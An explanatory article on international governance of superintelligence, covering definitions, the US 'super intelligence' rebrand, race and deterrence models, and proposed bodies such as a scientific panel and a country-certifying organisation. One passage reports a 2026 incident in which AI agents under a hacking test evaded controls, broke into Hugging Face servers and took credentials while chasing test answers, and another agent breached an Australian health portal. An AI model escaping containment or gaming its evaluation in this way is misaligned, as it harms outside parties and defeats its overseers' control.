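# International governance of artificial superintelligence: proposed institutions and the role of China-hosted forums

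## What superintelligence and international governance mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. Its international governance would consist of the agreements, institutions and regular meetings through which states decide whether anyone may build such a system, on what conditions, and who checks compliance. Very little of this exists. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written by a campaigner for a UN agreement, lists two UN resolutions on AI, three Security Council sessions, a Council of Europe treaty and several national laws, and objects that none of them addresses even human-level AI.

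States added three international arrangements on AI in 2026. A UN dialogue met in Geneva in July, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) the same month, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed in September to a dialogue between their countries. All three concern AI in general. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and China also hosts two large annual AI conferences, one in Shanghai and one in Wuzhen. Without defined terms, it is hard to judge how much these Chinese venues could contribute to an agreement on artificial superintelligence (ASI), because governments, companies and researchers use the same few words for different things.

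### Superintelligence, general intelligence and the frontier

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the word in *Superintelligence* (2014) to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He gave a chess program as a counterexample. Even if it beats every grandmaster, it does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom left open how a superintelligence would work and whether it would have any inner experience.

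He also described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence would do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would combine many lesser minds into one effective system. A quality superintelligence would be qualitatively smarter than people, as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Speed and collective superintelligence matter for treaty drafting because a developer might reach them with an AI of only human ability and enough computer chips to run it very quickly or in very many copies.

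Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold than ASI. It usually means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it and some writers require more than human-level ability. The article published by the Club of Rome defines AGI as also able to edit its own code and so grow steadily more intelligent. Under that definition, an AGI left running would become ASI. Under the simpler definition, the two are distinct, and states could in principle permit AGI while forbidding ASI.

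Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In 2026 these include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems that count as frontier change as developers release better ones, whereas ASI is a fixed level of capability that a frontier system may or may not reach.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some writers include this in the definition of ASI. The Club of Rome's article defines ASI as setting its own goals and acting independently of human control, which assumes an answer to a disputed question. Bostrom's definition concerns only ability, and a vastly capable system could conceivably still obey its operators. People can also lose control of weaker systems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* mentions numerous security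 incidents with AI "going rogue", though it describes today's models as nowhere near superintelligence.

Nobody can measure how far off ASI is, and estimates vary widely. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned late in 2026 that it is coming soon. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Tom's Hardware is at the sceptical end of the range, while a November 2025 piece for the Club of Rome considered greater-than-human intelligence possible within five to ten years. None of them offers a method that a reader could check, and Wang's employer is itself trying to build superintelligence. Treaties can be slow. States negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for nine years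 and waited another twelve for it to enter into force, which would be far too slow if Wang is right.

### "Super intelligence" as an American official term

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence of every kind. President Donald Trump called for the change in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the new term in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers. Statutes still use the old term, and agencies need not revise existing documents. The old term also remains in the title of an order Trump signed on 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial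 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The third section of the September order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls "artificial intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. As lawyers explain in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. A spam filter therefore counts as SI. The lawyers conclude that Trump changed the terminology but not the range of technologies covered by federal law.

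The meaning could still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition closer to the order's grand description of the technology, but only Congress can enact one. Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. Some in Washington also still use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. Tom's Hardware notes that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, a term that in the executive branch's sense would include even spam filters.

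In international talks, a "super intelligence dialogue" therefore need not concern ASI. The White House fact sheet from the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a US–China dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the same dialogue as one "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", which is almost the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House published its fact sheet four days before Trump signed the order, so the order's definition does not strictly govern it, but he had already announced the change of term at the UN.

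Trump said before the summit that SI would be "a big topic of discussion" and that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. This also suggests that he meant the existing AI industry, since he could not leave a machine where it is if nobody has built it. Xi Jinping used the term "AI" to raise a concern that also applies to ASI, saying that the two countries must ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". The label is therefore a poor guide to whether loss of control is under discussion. It may come up, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

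The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to adopt the new term. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's written claim that Xi seemed to like the phrase, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Two days after the spokesperson's statement, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the new arrangement an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", Yeni Şafak reported.

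### Kinds of agreement and kinds of meeting

International governance includes binding law as well as the standards, inspections and routine consultations through which states manage a shared problem without a common government. American officials have lately used "global governance" in a narrower, hostile sense. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Under the broader definition, the dialogue Kratsios was defending is already a form of international governance, though about the lightest one.

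A treaty, one of the stronger forms of international governance, is a written agreement that binds states under international law, such as the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). With most large treaties, a state first signs to announce its intention and takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The number of signatories, such as WAICO's 29, may therefore differ from the number of members. A treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

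A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on aims and procedures and leave hard limits to later protocols. To protect the ozone layer, governments promised in the Vienna Convention of 1985 to cooperate on research and share information, but did not restrict any chemicals. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they set a timetable for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. This approach lets states begin before they agree on numbers, but the protocols may never follow. A piece written for the Club of Rome calls for a UN framework convention on AGI along these lines.

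An intergovernmental organisation is a body that states create by agreement, with members, organs and a legal mandate. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, for example, has a General Conference of all its members, a 35-seat Board of Governors, and a staff that includes inspectors. Most intergovernmental organisations have no inspectors. Each has the powers its members wrote into its charter, and for many these are research, training and advice.

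A forum is a recurring meeting that can produce statements and contacts but cannot bind those who attend. The G20, a group of large economies, has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, and its communiqués create no legal duties. Governments still care what the communiqués say. Stan mentions that Washington asked the G20 not to govern AI, which it would have had little reason to do otherwise.

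Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 means talks between governments, such as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that American and Soviet negotiators opened in 1969. Track 2 means talks between scientists or other non-officials. At the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, physicists from both sides of the Cold War discussed ideas about nuclear testing and missile defence that officials later took up. Track 2 participants speak only for themselves, so they can suggest proposals their governments have not approved, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 means talks in which officials join non-officials in a private capacity.

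The remaining terms concern the number and type of participants. A bilateral agreement has two parties, like the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to keep their warships from colliding. A multilateral agreement has many parties, and governments make the decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has 193 member states. In a multistakeholder body, companies, engineers and civil-society groups share in the decisions. One example is ICANN, the California non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names, where governments sit on an advisory committee. Any of these arrangements can take the form of a forum or something firmer. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a multilateral forum. The General Assembly set it up by resolution 79/325, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening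 US China divide*.

### Whose consent an agreement would need

Which of these forms could work for ASI depends on who would have to agree. That group is small because companies in two countries, the United States and China, build nearly all frontier AI. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing in the AI race. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, interprets the September agreement as acknowledging that China is serious competition.

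Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train and run these systems, and the supply depends on a handful of firms. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC manufactures them, chiefly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, where Huawei leads the effort to develop replacements.

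A treaty without the United States or China would leave out a large part of frontier AI development, however many other states signed it. A deal between those two alone would cover nearly every current frontier developer. To restrict the chip supply as well, they would need cooperation from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan could not join a UN treaty in the ordinary way, because it has no UN seat and most states do not recognise it. Most UN members have neither a frontier developer nor a chip industry, so their signatures can give an agreement legitimacy, but they cannot directly slow frontier development.

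## Why states might coordinate: the argument and its critics

The case for an international agreement on ASI has four premises: ASI could do grave harm across borders, competition rewards those who cut back on safety, no state can remove the danger alone, and a workable agreement would be better than none. The conclusion needs all four, and critics disagree about which one fails. If ASI could harm only the country that built it, for instance, other states would have little to bargain over, and a state that could deal with the danger by itself would not need partners.

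### Harm that crosses borders

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to ASI may lose to its rival, end up at war with it, or lose control of what it builds. War and loss of control could both devastate countries that took no part in the race. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive lead, and here the likely rivals have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either rival would risk a preventive war while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but they think such a war would be more likely if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

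Humans could lose control of an ASI even if it had no hostility toward them. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Developers can also see what a system does in training but not why, and different goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Whatever its goal, an ASI could pursue it better if it had more resources and people could not switch it off. It could also copy itself over the internet, so national borders would offer little protection. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on this problem, included losing human control "altogether" among the harms that cross borders when he spoke in New Delhi in February 2026.

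All these arguments concern a machine that does not exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but the survey measures only opinion. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none.

Two incidents in 2026 bear on the premise, though both involved systems far short of ASI. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government,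 cites a Reuters count of nearly 700 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI connected its own agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

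Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA reports this in one sentence and does not explain how the agent got in or what it reached. It is still a clearer example of a cross-border incident than the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, whereas the Australian government has no authority over OpenAI.

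It is easy to read too much into either case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a hacking test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that one of the Hugging Face employees who analysed the attack thought the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". Most of the agents already had the correct answer and carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark them, so the whole operation earned them no extra points. They were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI gives its public models. Once staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. People regained control, which they might be unable to do with an ASI.

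The July breach supports a more modest claim, that today's agents can do damage nobody asked for, outside their developer's systems, before the developer notices. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models to reach comparable ability soon. The breach is not evidence of what goals an ASI would have. Outside scrutiny was also limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that reviewed the incident, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to a later report by Fortune (2026).

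In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to spread gradually, as electricity did. Factories took decades to profit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies likewise to adopt AI only as fast as they can learn to rely on it, however quickly it improves in the laboratory. They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could leave people far behind, since people keep extending their own abilities with tools, including AI. They would rather make societies more resilient to accidents and attacks than try to prevent superintelligence from being built.

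Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of overnight economic transformation. It is less reassuring about agents that act through the internet, since nobody at Hugging Face had to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to get in. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies, and the warnings OpenAI missed fit that reading. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), that AI systems beat human experts at persuasion. This casts some doubt on the prediction, although people can change their minds without acting against their interests.

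The political scientist James Fearon questions how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that people could hardly conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet viruses killed them anyway. The example shows that being hard to imagine does not make something improbable, but it does not establish how probable it is.

### Competition and safety

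The investor Jaan Tallinn told the New Delhi meeting that the leading AI companies are in a "cutthroat race". He said their executives have called for a slowdown, but none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier presented a small mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers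 a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

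If two teams have full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk is 80 per cent. If the original two teams halve their enmity, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. In the two-team example with full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for inspection schemes, which may show rivals exactly where they stand. But secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common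 aims, all of which reduce either the number of teams or the enmity between them.

The model shows what follows if precautions slow developers down and the first to finish takes nearly everything. It is not evidence that the real industry works this way.

### An illustration with invented payoffs

In a simpler case, two states, A and B, each choose between restraining and racing. This shows what an agreement would have to change. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

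| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by also showing restraint. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get from mutual restraint.

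Now suppose that an agreement puts an expected penalty on racing, equal to the size of the sanction times the chance that it is imposed. A sanction of 3 with a 50% chance of being imposed gives an expected penalty of 1.5. A lone racer now gets 3.5, which is less than 4, so A prefers to restrain if B does. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is more than the 0 A would get by restraining alone, so A prefers to race if B does. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If B restrains with probability p, A can expect 4p from restraint and 3.5p + 0.5(1 − p), or 3p + 0.5, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above one half.

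If the expected penalty k is between 1 and 2, A should choose restraint only if p is greater than 2 − k. At a penalty of 1.2, A must be more than 80 per cent confident that B will also show restraint, while at 1.8 it need only be more than 20 per cent confident. A penalty below 1 does not change A's choice, because racing is still better whatever B does. Above 2, restraint is better whatever B does, so A does not have to trust B.

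Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that governments face such a dilemma. They begin with a similar table and revise it. They argue that mutual racing is worse than its supporters admit, because it leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability and for legislation and other social responses that nobody can rush. A lone racer may also gain less, because rivals can steal its models and a small lead may not bring military dominance. In the revised table, lone racing and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

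That is true only in the strict sense. In the same table, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never leaves it worse off. Their better argument is that states influence each other, so a government that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, while one that declares a race may provoke the contest it feared. They also point out, without including it in the table, that human extinction could be far worse than a rival's victory. If mutual racing were worth −1 instead of 2 in the illustration above, a state whose rival was committed to racing would do better to hold back, even without a treaty.

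It therefore matters whether anyone is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on doing so, while an advisory commission recommended in 2024 that the US government start a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Intentions may change quickly, and neither government can be sure of the other's.

Competition can also reward safety. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND), Jackson (2026) argues that the value of AI to a country depends on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about companies, noting that self-driving car developers with poor safety practices fell behind. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after the July breach. These pressures work well when accidents happen early, stay small and hurt the firm that caused them. With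 ASI, the first serious accident might be too severe to recover from, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the firm.

### What one state can do alone

A government can license or pause the laboratories on its own territory, but not those abroad. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, explains why the race is worse than a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that waits is fairly safe as long as it can retaliate, because the fear of retaliation deters a first strike. A state that waits in the AGI race has no such protection, because a leader that keeps control of its AGI will dominate it, and a leader that loses control will ruin them both. The prediction of domination assumes that the leader gains absolute superiority, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute, but the risk of shared ruin does not depend on that assumption.

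*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan that a state could begin without the agreement of others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the Meta executive who warned in late 2026 that superintelligence was near. Under their plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance through AI. The sabotage could begin covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to missile strikes on data centres, which are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. If every major power expects its rivals to act in this way, none stands to gain by racing. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return.

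Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable signal to retaliate, while it is hard to name an equally clear moment at which an AI project becomes intolerable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress, so they might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis fears that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its programme, because it would lose roughly as much by stopping as by being sabotaged.

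Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer most of these points. Their red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They expect that process to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that threats can deter without an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger of premature attacks to the race itself, since states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's ASI project even without a doctrine of deterrence.

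That last reply is largely right, but it doesn't establish that announcing the threats would make anyone safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could at most delay ASI, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without giant data centres. If developers also learn to defend themselves against cyberattacks, missiles will be the only threat left, and the likely targets belong to nuclear powers. A government that mistakenly believed its rival was close to ASI could then start a nuclear war by attacking an ordinary data centre.

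MAIM and agreement between states also overlap. The minimal version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, settle the steps between a warning and an attack, and arrange inspections of data centres. They say the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. In the illustration, the threat of sabotage penalises racing before any treaty exists, and inspections make states less likely to sabotage the wrong target.

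Others at RAND would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis, much as the Cold War powers made their rivalry more stable by protecting their ability to retaliate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state can build much of this resilience by itself. It would help against a rival's attack or a limited accident, but it's much less clear that it would help against a system more capable than everyone defending against it.

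### Whether an agreement would be better than none

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an enforced agreement would reverse the incentive to be reckless. If breaking the rules leaves developers worse off than keeping them, careful developers gain an advantage over careless ones. The Cold War also shows that bitter rivals can cooperate when they have to. Yet they acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist for enforcement strong enough to restrain a major power, and they offer severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

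Without such enforcement, an agreement might be worse than none. In the illustration, racing remains the dominant strategy if the expected penalty is below 1, and a state that trusts the treaty while its rival cheats gets 0. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about voluntary halts, which they think wary governments would refuse unless someone could detect and stop violations. The premise therefore depends mostly on whether an agreement is "workable". For ASI, that depends largely on how well states can check one another's data centres and chips.

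An agreement with real powers could be abused, because whoever enforced it would have to inspect data centres in every major country and overrule governments that objected. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make tyranny more durable, because no freer country would remain outside to compete with it or set an example. Narayanan and Kapoor have the more immediate worry that if governments restrict advanced AI to a few approved developers, those developers will become more powerful and a failure at any one of them will do more damage.

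A race can also concentrate power, and with fewer safeguards. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive advantage from ASI could replace the system of independent states with a hierarchy it controls. Rejecting a powerful international institution would therefore not guarantee that states remain independent. The danger from such an institution also depends on what it does. A single international laboratory licensed to build ASI would hold the most powerful technology in the world. A body that only checked that nobody was building ASI would hold inspection rights, which states can divide, limit in time, and put under a board, as they have with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

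A long halt would also postpone the possible benefits of AGI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say include faster economic growth and cures for diseases. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ASI, the world would be delaying those benefits to avoid something that was never going to happen. Their objection is therefore much stronger against a halt than against measures that are also useful for ordinary AI, such as incident reporting. Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, treated incident reporting as a priority in New Delhi, where he also said that developers should occasionally pause to test their systems.

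Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even to notify each other of serious AI incidents, Washington and Beijing would each first have to make their own companies report them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

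## Scientific panels, certification bodies and joint laboratories

States could give an international body for AI many tasks besides incident reporting. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight broader functions. Four concern science and technology: conducting safety research, building expert consensus on benefits and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, assign these functions to four possible bodies.

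| Proposed body | What it would do | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance and control inputs | International Civil Aviation Organization, Financial Action Task Force, International Atomic Energy Agency |
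| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy frontier AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research on a large scale | CERN, the ITER fusion project |

They also judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs would help with rivalry between states, that developing and sharing frontier AI might help, and that safety research and expert consensus would not. A scientific panel could therefore succeed in building expert consensus without slowing a race to ASI.

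LawAI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviews 49 proposals and divides them into seven models. It separates political consensus from scientific consensus, and the coordination of national policies from enforcement. It also includes emergency response, which Ho and colleagues do not list but which could matter a great deal if people were losing control of an AI system. Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals for new bodies often draw on organisations founded decades ago, whereas states now tend to extend existing rules, adapt existing bodies or sign non-binding agreements. Three of the precedents below date from 1944, 1954 and 1964.

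### A scientific panel

Every few years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits hundreds of scientists, nominated by governments, to assess published research. It does no research of its own. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and may change the wording only if it stays consistent with the scientists' full report. The panel informs policy but does not prescribe it. A government that joins gets a say over the wording and takes on no duty to cut emissions, which helps explain why nearly every state belongs.

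The Commission on Frontier AI would apply this method to AI. LawAI describes several other proposed variations. Kemp and colleagues wanted a full assessment every three years, with quicker reports on urgent questions. Mulgan and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory that would also keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems. In 2018, France and Canada set out to create an intergovernmental panel on AI, but the plan turned into the Global Partnership on AI, a looser grouping. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

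The IPCC had a mature science to draw on. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries used about 14,000 papers. Governments had also sponsored joint climate assessments for almost two decades before they founded the panel in 1988. AI has no comparable record, and the gap is wider for ASI, which cannot be measured because it does not exist. Experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. The companies that build existing systems own much of the evidence about them and need not share it.

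This lack of settled science also makes it harder to keep politics out. Climate scientists can point to a large body of agreed results when a government objects to a sentence in a report. Ho and colleagues fear that AI experts nominated by governments would have much less protection from political pressure. A small panel of leading specialists might agree sooner, but fewer governments would trust it. Any panel would also have to work quickly, since a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Ho and colleagues still think the aim is worthwhile, but suggest that less formal advisory groups may suit it better.

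A panel would have a better chance with narrower questions. It could hardly settle how likely an ASI is to escape human control, but with access to the models it could test whether today's systems can conduct AI research without people, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed. Agreement on the facts would not by itself produce restraint. Governments have accepted the IPCC's reports since 1990, but global emissions have risen since then.

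### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and supervise its own developers. The IAIO would check whether the country's laws met an international minimum and whether its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

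Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground aircraft, but national authorities can. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the ICAO minimum. Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

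The financial precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors review a country's laws and judge whether the authorities achieve 11 defined results, so good laws are not enough if nobody enforces them. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Many states outside FATF also follow its standards.

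These schemes work because countries badly want to avoid losing landing rights in large markets or easy dealings with foreign banks. A study cited by Trager and colleagues found that most international treaties fail to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance do much better. After a century of accidents and investigations, regulators also broadly know what makes an airline safe.

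Trager and colleagues expect several groups to see an advantage in joining. States with leading developers would keep access to foreign markets, and poorer states would gain access to AI and could borrow the IAIO's inspectors instead of training their own. Companies would face one set of minimum rules, and careful firms would not lose business to rivals in laxer countries. Developers also have reason to fear a public backlash after someone else's accident, like the one the nuclear industry faced after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Because national regulators would deal with the companies, a state would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors were stealing its secrets.

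A certified country would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Model licences would depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for models, to be adjusted as methods improve, and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month at a realistic pace.

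### One country that breaks the rules

Suppose Norland, an invented country with one frontier developer and several large data centres, has passed the licensing laws and holds a certificate. Its government wants more investment, so it quietly tells the regulator to stop checking compliance. The developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP without first submitting its plans or assessing the risks, and the data centre that rents it the chips does not report the training run.

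At the next audit, the IAIO finds that Norland's laws still meet the standard but that nobody enforces them. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country can lose its certificate either for lax rules or for not enforcing them, so Norland fails the audit. If the IAIO followed FATF's practice, it might first put Norland on a grey list and tell it what to fix. Norland does nothing, and the IAIO withdraws its certificate.

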